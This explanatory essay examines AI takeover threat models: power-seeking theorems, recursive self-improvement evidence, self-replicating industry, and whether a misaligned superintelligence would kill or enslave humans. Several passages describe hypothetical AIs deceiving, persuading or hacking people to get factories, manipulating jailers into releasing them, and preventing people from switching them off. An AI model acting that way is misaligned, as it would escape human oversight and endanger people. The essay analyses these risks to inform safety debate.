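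The answer also depends on what "power" means. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would do that too. Tarsney gives an example in which one agent's power takes nothing away from the others. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept whatever toppings any of the others suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, which is the situation the Skynet scenario describes.

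### When can we rank choices by power?

Tarsney accepts many of these criticisms but thinks there is some truth in the original idea. He responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. Thorstad's 2026 paper doesn't discuss Tarsney's response.

Instead of rewards collected along the way, Tarsney uses a decision tree. At some points in the tree the agent chooses a branch, at others chance does, and every path ends in a final outcome. A plan for getting through the tree gives each outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. The agent gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and picks the plan with the highest average utility. To represent complete ignorance about its goals, he imagines drawing the utilities at random under three conditions:

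- The draw is symmetric, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely result.
- It doesn't rule out any region of possible utilities in advance.
- The chance that the agent values every outcome equally is zero.

In Tarsney's simplest sense of power, one branch gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. He proved that a random agent is more likely to choose the branch with more power, because its best lottery is never worse than the other branch's best, and for some goals the extra lottery is the best of all. If the larger set of lotteries surrounds the smaller one on every side, the agent is practically certain to choose the larger set, because there it can improve on its favourite lottery from the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

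Survival fits this pattern fairly well. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could in theory get much the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival usually gives it more power. The same reasoning applies to free information, since an agent can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing power may also expand an agent's options in every direction, though Tarsney admits that this requires considerable idealisation.

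Most real choices don't fit the pattern, because they close off some possibilities while opening others. In Thorstad's example, robbing a bank would give him whatever the money can buy but rule out every future in which he never robbed one. Neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's, so Tarsney's simplest result doesn't predict what he will do.

Tarsney tried broader definitions, including one that counts one branch as more powerful than another if its lotteries contain a relabelled copy of the other's. He then proved that no definition can rank every pair of branches and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares two kinds of influence, illustrated here with four outcomes. On one branch, the agent can remove any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. On the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome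 to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. The table gives the average utility that two kinds of agent could expect from each branch, and from the power to choose any outcome with certainty.

| | Remove one outcome | Boost one outcome | Choose any outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

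An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid its one bad outcome, so it prefers the power to remove an outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants its one good outcome and prefers the power to make an outcome more likely. Tarsney's three conditions are compatible with almost all random agents being close to the first type, or with almost all being close to the second. Unless we know more about where an agent's goals come from, we can't tell which branch it is likely to take, and neither branch simply offers more power than the other.

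### Near-absolute power

This difficulty disappears in the last column of the table. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every agent has a favourite outcome, or several equal favourites, so no agent could expect to do better than it would with absolute power. He doubts that absolute power is possible in practice, but almost-absolute power would be almost as valuable. An agent with a realistic chance of getting it would be tempted to try, unless it already expected to do very well without it or trying would mean giving up too much.

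How much absolute power would tempt an agent still depends on its goals, as it did for the cautious machine that would attempt a takeover only at good odds. If failure meant its worst outcome, the hard-to-please agent in the table would give up its preferred branch for any chance of absolute power above 50 per cent, while the easy-to-please one would take no risk.

The Skynet scenario assumes that near-absolute power is within reach, since nobody in it can stop the superintelligence from taking what it wants. Tarsney's result is more informative there than in the case he contrasts it with, a world like today's in which many powers compete, even the strongest can't hope for anything like total control, and pursuing power is very risky. So the argument for power-seeking gets stronger the more of the scenario's other steps we grant, but it doesn't help us judge whether a machine could get into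 such a position.

Even near-absolute power may also fail to give an agent the outcome it wants most. If an outcome includes the history that led up to it, a machine that seizes the world can no longer bring about a future in which people never lost control. A machine that cared enough about that future would be worse off, by its own standards, after a successful coup. Tarsney considers a similar case, an agent averse to seeking power as such. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, this aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power, so the overall tendency to seek power may remain. But developers who successfully train an agent to be averse to seizing power do know something about it.

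Tarsney isn't sure that it will be hard to train machines not to seek power. But he argues that if they would seek it by default, developers should hesitate to assume, before releasing a new system, that they have trained the tendency out of it. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad wants a much stronger argument before governments treat the danger as established. These positions are compatible, since people can take precautions against a danger without predicting that it will occur.

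The theorems give people good reason not to trust a very capable machine with unknown goals to avoid seeking power, especially if it plans far ahead and could gain almost everything. No one has proved Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for a wide range of agents. Supporting it would take evidence about the goals that training produces, and about how much it matters for those goals whether people stay in control.

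## Could an AI improve itself and then build its own industry?

In the Skynet scenario, software gains near-absolute power by first becoming much better than people at research, then acquiring mines, power stations and factories that run without human workers. The evidence for these two steps is very uneven. Researchers have spent 2026 measuring how much AI contributes to AI research, while the case for an industry that builds itself rests mostly on engineering studies and arithmetic.

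### Good's argument and Vinge's

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) begins with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. People would never have to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good made the argument in 1965 and thought someone would probably build the machine before the end of the twentieth century.

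"Unquestionably" was too strong, because the improvements could shrink with each generation. Suppose a machine designs a successor twice as good as itself, that successor designs one 50 per cent better, the next designs one 25 per cent better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but quality never reaches five times its starting level.

Vernor Vinge quoted Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also expected change to speed up sharply, because people can work out solutions in their heads thousands of times faster than animals evolve them through natural selection, and machines would be faster still. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence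 arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

But Vinge doubted that speed alone would be enough, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight after a thousand dog years. The same doubt applies to recent forecasts that count how many AI researchers a company could run, since a million mediocre researchers may never have an idea that one brilliant researcher would. Vinge also wrote that if nobody could automate the complicated design work behind better chips, hardware would level off, progress would end, and the runaway would not happen.

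*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a self-improvement loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres, as well as through one program rewriting its own code, which is how people often picture it. The improvements from one round only have to help produce the next. By that description, AI companies already have such a loop, and the dispute is about how strong it is.

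### When progress speeds up and when it fades

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model of the loop. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate this research.

Let $A$ be the quality of AI software and $E$ the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

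$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps and $\beta$ measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software on the same chips amounts to more researchers or better ones. If effort rises in proportion to quality, so that $E = kA$, the growth rate of quality is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

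This rises as the software improves if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1. Roughly, $r$ is the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. Each doubling of quality takes less time than the one before if $r$ is above 1, but if $r$ is below 1, each takes longer and progress slows.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated $r$ from the history of three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the results to get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. They start from software that doubles in quality every four and a half months. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, and by the end, what is now a year's progress would take about five weeks. If $\lambda$ were 0.81 instead, $r$ would be 0.8, each doubling would take about 15 per cent longer than the last, and the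 same nine doublings would take more than six years.

The historical estimates are too rough to tell these two futures apart. In two of the three subfields, the 90 per cent range for $r$ includes values below 1. The data also come from years when companies were adding chips very quickly, so some of the progress attributed to better ideas may have come from more hardware, which would make the estimates of $r$ too high. Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the estimates could be too low, including that most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

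The model can't hold for ever. On the same figures, each doubling takes less time than the last until progress becomes infinitely fast after about 19 months, less than two months after it passes ten times today's speed. Chan and colleagues accept that the mathematics breaks down there, because researchers have to solve some problems in order and chips can run only so fast. Physical limits on computing must also eventually push $r$ below 1, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

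Full automation of research would start with a large AI workforce. OpenAI's computers can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens, or fragments of words, a day. AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens per task on research tasks that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, the computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate also assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems.

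### Chips, experiments and the slowest step

Twenty million artificial researchers would still have to share the same computers. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

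If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Such an explosion may be possible if small experiments are a good guide to large models. Researchers can already predict some results by extrapolating from very small models, but Chan and colleagues say nobody has enough data to tell how well this will work more broadly.

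Some ideas also pay off only on large machines. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings big gains when developers have a lot of computing for training and fairly small ones when they don't. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

$$C = \min(A, T)\times T,$$

where $C$ is the capability of the AI, $A$ is the quality of its algorithms and $T$ is the computing available for training. Better algorithms help until $A$ reaches $T$. After that, capability stays at $T^2$ until somebody builds more chips, however many brilliant ideas the researchers have.

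A single task that is hard to improve can also stall research. Say training a model involves two processes that each use one unit of computing, and AI finds a way to do one of them with a hundredth of the computing. The total falls from 2 to 1.01, so efficiency almost doubles. Further work on the improved process can save at most another 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of progress a "growth spurt", and its early part would look much like the start of an explosion to people inside the company.

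Training time could also be a bottleneck, since the largest runs can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. They can also use revenue from better models to buy more chips. This creates another loop, but a slower one, because chip factories take years to build.

### The evidence by November 2026

Anthropic's own figures show that automation is spreading fast. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff once used chatbots to write short snippets of code, which they copied into their text editors, whereas coding agents can now write whole files. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that Claude "leads", meaning that it completes the work with only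 high-level human supervision, rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, so other researchers should check them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports more mixed results. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing code to run finished models. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40 per cent. By that estimate, a team of six with agents is worth a team of ten without them, which would make each person about two thirds more productive.

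None of these figures measures the strength of the loop, since a company could automate nearly all its coding and then spend its days waiting for experiments to finish. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate that strength by multiplying three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

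If the product is above 1, progress would keep speeding up even if the company hired nobody and bought no more chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the effect of research on algorithms at 1. They put the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5. If $x$ is the effect of capability on research effort, the condition is

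$$1 \times x \times 6.5 > 1,$$

which gives $x > 0.15$. Each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

Claude's score rose by 16 points between a model released in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive, a gain of 9 per cent per point, since $1.09^{16}$ is about 4. They would have had to become about nine times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore concluded that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration. They think the engineers' estimate is much too high, but that the gain per point is growing.

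That conclusion depends heavily on the estimate that algorithms triple in efficiency each year, which dates from 2024. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate of a tenfold improvement. If tenfold is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent a point, so 9 per cent would be enough. Two considerations support the original conclusion. Research effort has probably grown faster too since coding agents arrived, and making engineers four times as productive doesn't make experiments run four times as fast. In a research note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's co-authors wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

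METR published newer evidence on 5 November, after an 11-week study of Anthropic that drew on confidential research, interviews and data from unreleased models. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. That is very close to a twofold acceleration, and in September the company had found no sustained acceleration of that size. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that the pace would have risen by only about a fifth without it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year. But it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

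This is better evidence of acceleration than the companies' counts of code, but it doesn't show that the acceleration sustains itself. The pace could rise by this factor once and then hold steady, just as a car can speed up from 50 to 95 kilometres an hour and stay at 95.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. The company was also about to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons to want an independent team to repeat the work, although they don't show that the 1.9 figure is wrong.

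*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys published experiments and describes systems that modify themselves, keep the useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making further changes. None of the studies establishes reliably accelerating improvement.

Some forecasters expect an intelligence explosion soon anyway. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

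Even if they are right, the explosion could be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is likely to accelerate first on tasks whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as optimising code or proving theorems. An AI could become very good at making training cheaper but remain poor at running a copper mine, where feedback is slow and mistakes are expensive.

### Factories that build factories

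Human industry already reproduces itself, with people doing part of the work. Steelworks supply the steel for new steelworks. At 3 per cent growth a year, the economy doubles in about 23 years. The number of workers limits how fast industry can grow, since it takes about two decades to raise and train one. If robots did all the work, factories could make the workers too.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this is where humans could lose control. In a CNN story carried by Scripps News, he said that robots able to build power plants, factories and more robots would be "in some sense a new mechanical life form". Elon Musk wants to build such robots. He has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for releasing the first ones, called Optimus, to consumers, and none of them is building other robots.

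In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a factory for the Moon that would start as a 100-tonne seed and copy itself in a year, using lunar soil and sunlight. The designers expected to make most of the parts on site and bring a small share, such as electronics, from Earth.

That small share becomes a serious problem as the factory grows. If 1 per cent of the machinery has to come from outside, an industry with the mass of Mercury would need about $3.3\times10^{21}$ kilograms of imports, roughly three million times the mass of everything people have built. So the factory eventually has to make all its own parts. Computer chips are probably the hardest, because they require extremely pure materials and some of the world's most precise machines.

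Molecular machines might copy themselves much faster. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a replicator that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, so that one becomes more than 68 billion in ten hours. His general-purpose replicators don't exist, but some bacteria can divide almost as fast, every twenty minutes.

They would also need a great deal of power. If building a kilogram of machinery takes $e$ joules and each kilogram of existing machinery supplies $p$ watts, the system needs at least

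$$t = \frac{e}{p}$$

seconds to collect the energy for a copy of itself. In a paper published in 2000, Robert Freitas, who had worked on the NASA study, assumed that replicators feeding on living matter would use about 100 million joules per kilogram. With a supply of 10 watts per kilogram, copying would take nearly four months. To copy themselves in 1,000 seconds, replicators would need 100 kilowatts per kilogram, roughly a hundred times what a car engine delivers for its weight. All the sunlight that the Earth absorbs could support only about a billion tonnes of them at that speed. A one-tonne swarm would reach that size in eight and a half hours and then have to slow down, unless it found another source of energy.

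Freitas was mainly interested in the heat that replicators would give off. He calculated that they would take about 20 months to eat the whole living world if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C. Faster replicators would give off more heat and so be easier to detect. People would therefore have time to notice an accidental leak of grey goo and respond, but this is less reassuring if a superintelligence starts only after making sure that nobody can respond.

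### Taking planets apart

Repeated doubling makes the starting size matter surprisingly little. A million tonnes of machinery would have to double about 48 times to reach the mass of Mercury, $3.3\times10^{23}$ kilograms:

$$\log_2\frac{3.3\times10^{23}}{10^{9}} \approx 48.$$

Starting with only a thousand tonnes would add ten doublings. The total time depends much more on how long each doubling takes.

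| Doubling time | Time for 48 doublings |
|---|---|
| 23 years, like an economy growing at 3 per cent | about 1,100 years |
| One year, like the NASA lunar factory | 48 years |
| One month | 4 years |
| 1,000 seconds, like Drexler's replicators | about 13 hours |

The last row shows only what the arithmetic would give if there were no limits on power and heat. The other rows are based on doubling that never slows down, although a growing industry would use up the easiest ores and the best sites first.

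Nearly all the growth would come at the end, so after 38 doublings the machines would have used only about a thousandth of the planet. But they could displace humanity much earlier, because after about 20 doublings they would weigh as much as everything people have built, and an industry that size could compete with humanity's for almost anything.

Taking a planet apart also means lifting it out of its own gravity. For a planet of mass $M$ and radius $R$, with the same density throughout, the energy needed is

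$$E = \frac{3GM^2}{5R},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant. Energy lost as heat in the process would come on top of this.

| | Mercury | Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to take it apart (joules) | $1.8\times10^{30}$ | $2.2\times10^{32}$ |
| Time using only the sunlight that reaches it | about 330,000 years | about 40 million years |
| Time using the Sun's whole output | about 80 minutes | about a week |

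The one-week figure in the last row applies only to a machine that already has collectors all around the Sun, so the Earth would be a poor place to start. Mercury would be better because it has weaker gravity and stronger sunlight.

*Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg about how a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies, includes a plan for dismantling Mercury. Machines on the planet dig up rock, turn it into solar collectors and launch them into orbit around the Sun. The collectors beam power back, which lets the machines dig faster. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the collectors would turn a third of the sunlight into usable power, that a tenth of this power would go into lifting material, that half of the planet would make suitable collectors, and that each load would take five years to process and put in orbit. On these assumptions,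 dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four.

Once the loop is running, energy doesn't limit it. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector receives about 9 kilowatts. A tenth of a third of that is 300 watts, enough to lift a kilogram off the planet every eight hours or so, or more than a tonne a year. If a square metre of new collector weighs a kilogram, the first one lifts the material for hundreds more in its first year. The five-year processing time is therefore the important assumption. It is also the hardest to check, because it depends on an entire industry that refines, builds and repairs everything without people.

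### Would anyone let it?

All this assumes that the machine can start building. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW in Sydney, thinks the paperclip story is wrong about this because it confuses intelligence with power. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, he argues that turning the planet into paperclip factories would require planning permission, and that even if the machine got it, interest groups would go to court and environmental activists would block the bulldozers. He compares paperclip factories to data centres, which people increasingly oppose.

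Some evidence supports Walsh's view. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. According to Chan and colleagues, even AI that was better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because it would still have to run experiments, set up supplies of specialised materials and comply with regulations.

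Soares told CNN that the AI he worries about could "start from almost nothing" and end up with its own weapons, or with more advanced technology than ours. Such an AI would not need to take over anything that people guard, so his view amounts to a reply to Walsh, though he wasn't responding to him. Soares also thinks that humans could pass the point of no return without noticing. By the time they decided to switch the machines off, the machines would have the robots, the power stations and the ability to prevent it.

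Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, calls appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving" and asks for a chain of physical evidence. "Almost nothing" does leave out the hardest part, which is getting the first laboratory or factory. Software on a rented server can't do physical work, so it would have to get one from people by paying, persuading, deceiving or hacking them. Each purchase and delivery would give somebody a chance to ask questions. Permits could also slow the growth. If copying a factory took one year and getting permission took two, 48 doublings would take 144 years instead of 48.

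This kind of friction works only while people want to refuse and still can. Vinge argued that automation's economic and military advantages are so large that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and, over the years, gives them "helpful advice" that leads to the prisoner's release. An AI whose good advice had made its owners rich might not have to hide its first factory, because they might help it get planning permission.

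Walsh's objection is therefore strongest against a machine that escapes and tries to build an industry from scratch while the authorities are looking for it. It is much weaker if companies have already built many robots and automated factories for commercial reasons. The permits would already be in place, and a misaligned AI would only need to control the software that runs the machines.

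## Would it kill humans, enslave them or leave them alone?

Suppose a misaligned superintelligence controls mines, power stations and factories that run and repair themselves without people. It could then do almost anything it liked with the 8.3 billion humans alive. In the Terminator films, Skynet tries to exterminate humans because it fears them. People who argue that a real superintelligence could displace humanity think it might kill people because they are a threat or because their land and bodies are useful, or that its industry might make the Earth unliveable as a side effect.

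### People as a threat

A superintelligence with its own industry would have little to fear from human armies. Nate Soares suggests in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have built one superintelligence could still endanger it by building another, which could be a serious rival. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them for ever while clever people looked for ways to evade it.

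Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, disagreed in a comment on the post. He argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion by devoting much less than a trillionth of its resources to security. Another commenter thought a machine could assign several AI police officers to every person. As far as anyone knows, building a superintelligence takes many chips and a lot of electricity, so the police would know what to look for.

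An AI has more reason to fear people before it has taken control. Christiano thinks a weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or kill them because it couldn't otherwise be sure they were harmless. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt adds that failed attempts to seize power could kill many people before one succeeded. But he also says that an AI may need human allies during a takeover, which would give it a reason for restraint.

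### Atoms, land and sunlight

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's remark that human beings consist of useful resources, "such as conveniently located atoms". The atoms are a weak reason to kill anyone. If the average person weighs 50 kilograms, all living people together weigh about $4\times10^{11}$ kilograms and would fit in a cube 750 metres on a side. The Earth weighs about 14 trillion times as much.

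The energy in living things is modest too. On the figures Benson-Tilsen and Soares used, stripping the land of living things would give a machine a one-time supply of energy equal to about ten days of sunlight. Christiano calls the benefit a rounding error. Soares thinks an indifferent machine would still take it, because a slightly earlier start could let its spacecraft reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries those galaxies out of range.

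Land is a better reason to displace humans than matter is, because a machine on Earth would run short of sunlight and room for radiators long before it ran short of matter. Farms and pasture alone cover more than a third of the world's land.

### Death as a side effect

A machine could kill people without attacking them, by taking the land they need. If it covered the farms with solar panels, people would starve. Soares told CNN, in a story Scripps News carried, that escaped AIs with no concern for people would by default "transform the world into a configuration that we cannot survive". Waste heat could make the world unlivable for people, and so could pollution that poisons them but doesn't harm machines.

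*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends a story in which a superintelligence pushes its technology close to the physical limits and boils the oceans by using them as coolant. The heat would kill people long before the water boiled. Boiling the oceans would take about $3.6\times10^{27}$ joules, roughly what the Earth absorbs from the Sun in a thousand years, so only an enormous industry could do it quickly.

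Soares also argues that the living world would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere. That depends on where the collectors are. A shell inside the Earth's orbit would re-emit the Sun's power as infrared, so the Earth would still receive some warmth, but plants can't grow on infrared and people would lose their food anyway. If the collectors were all outside the Earth's orbit, sunlight would still reach the planet. Christiano thinks climate damage from rapid industrialisation, which would also come sooner, is a much more important and plausible danger than the enclosure of the Sun.

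### The dispute of September 2026

The possibility that AI might kill everyone became front-page news after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his claim that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He said the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

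Other researchers gave higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without specifying a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Soares told CNN that "literally everyone on the planet dying" was the most likely outcome.

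International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, who said that more senior employees were generally more worried. It also quotes Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, who suspected that some of the messaging was "PR and marketing" ahead of the companies' share sales. That suspicion is less plausible for Coxon, since he was leaving.

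Eric Xing, the machine-learning professor who asked for a chain of physical evidence, also has a doctorate in microbiology. He told CNN that making a dangerous virus is like building with Lego without instructions, because the sequence, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right. If it were easy, he said, drug design would be easy too. He also said that laws and controls on supplies already stop people from making chemical weapons, even though the blueprints are public. Soares and the AI Futures Project's Thomas Larsen replied that a superintelligence might trick people into helping or use an automated laboratory.

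Xing's point about supplies, like Walsh's objection about planning permission, applies mainly to a machine that still depends on what people sell it. Xing's point about biology would still apply if the machine owned the laboratories, though such a machine would have other ways to kill people.

In 2025, a team at RAND, an American research institute, looked at whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The team expected to find no scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are adaptable, numerous and spread across the planet. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

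The team concluded that even a war using every nuclear weapon in the world would probably leave survivors. It could not rule out extinction through engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate, but thought that either would be immensely hard to bring about. An AI would need to meet four conditions:

- have extinction as an objective
- control the physical systems that create the threat
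- persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing for long enough
- keep going without human support after society began to collapse

A superintelligence with its own industry would already meet the second and fourth conditions, and it might not need people's help. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI in control would not need to hurry, since it could have billions of years to finish. The scattered survivors who make extinction so difficult in RAND's analysis would be safe only if the AI never looked for them later.

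Vermeer's team at RAND studied nuclear war, disease and climate change as ways of killing people deliberately, and he writes that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The team didn't study an industry that spreads over the planet for some other purpose. Such an industry wouldn't need to meet the first condition, having extinction as an objective, so his conclusion doesn't contradict the argument about side effects.

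### Whose intention would it be?

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all humans. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), they now run an institute that is trying to give AI safety a mathematical foundation.

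Their first question is whether anyone intended to kill. If nobody did, the event is unintentional. If someone did, the intention belonged to a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or an AI. They put each case in the first category that fits, and have a story for each:

| Category | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Unintentional | Robots come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farms, and people starve |
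| States | Automated defences answer each other's attacks until a border conflict becomes a world war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a disease |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in simulations until it works |
| AI | AI systems seize power, build an economy that doesn't need people, and use the survivors as material |

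Only the last story resembles Skynet. In the stories about states, institutions and individuals, machines that pursued their owners' goals perfectly could still help kill everyone, so solving the alignment problem wouldn't be enough to prevent those deaths.

The first category is not clear-cut. Critch and Tsimerman count an event as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some of the victims, yet in their unintentional story machines kill violent protesters "as pests", although most people starve without anyone wanting them dead. A superintelligence that took the farmland, knowing that people would starve but not aiming at it, would seem to belong in the same category. If so, much of the scenario that people seriously argue for is closer to an industrial disaster than to the war in the films.

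### Would it need slaves?

Human labour would be most valuable to an AI that couldn't yet maintain itself. Today's robots can't keep mines, chip factories and power stations running without people, so an AI that killed its technicians would soon lose its electricity. Samuel Butler expected machines to look after humans because they would depend on human labour. In The Terminator, Skynet keeps a few prisoners alive to load bodies.

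Force might be a poor way to get this labour. Slaves need guards, and a resentful engineer could easily ruin a chip factory's delicate equipment. Paying people would probably be easier for an AI with money. In the AI story by Critch and Tsimerman, the law bars advanced systems from using robots in public, so they run companies through human employees. The instructions are kind and helpful, but the employees feel demoralised because they know robots could do the work. Later, the systems quietly build enough robots to manage without people.

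A machine that could maintain itself would have no economic reason to keep slaves. Someone doing hard physical work eats about 3.7 kilowatt-hours of food a day and delivers perhaps 0.6 kilowatt-hours of work. If crops turn 1 per cent of sunlight into food, growing that food takes 370 kilowatt-hours of sunlight. A solar panel that is 20 per cent efficient, driving a motor that is 80 per cent efficient, could do the same work with less than four kilowatt-hours of sunlight. These figures leave out the energy needed to build and control a robot, but the gap is about a hundredfold. With a battery, the robot could also work at night.

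The remaining reason to keep people captive would be that the machine valued something about people themselves. Greenblatt considers an AI that comes to care about humans in the wrong way because they featured heavily in its training. It might, for example, rewire everyone's brain to approve of it, which he counts as death. He thinks such motives are unlikely and puts the chance that they would cause many deaths after a takeover at perhaps 8 per cent.

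### Human batteries

In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in pods and use them as a source of power after humans have blocked out the Sun. The plan fails because a body can't give off more energy than its food supplied. Once someone has stopped growing,

$$E_{\text{food}} = E_{\text{heat}} + E_{\text{work}} + E_{\text{waste}}.$$

A human runs on about 100 watts, nearly all of which becomes heat if the body lies still in a pod. Body heat is hard to use because it is only slightly warmer than its surroundings. With skin and tubing at 310 K and a room at 293 K, the largest share that any engine could turn into electricity is

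$$1-\frac{293}{310} \approx 5.5\%,$$

so each person would supply at most five and a half watts. If the machines burned the food in an ordinary power station instead, with an efficiency of 40 per cent, they would get 40 watts and wouldn't need the people.

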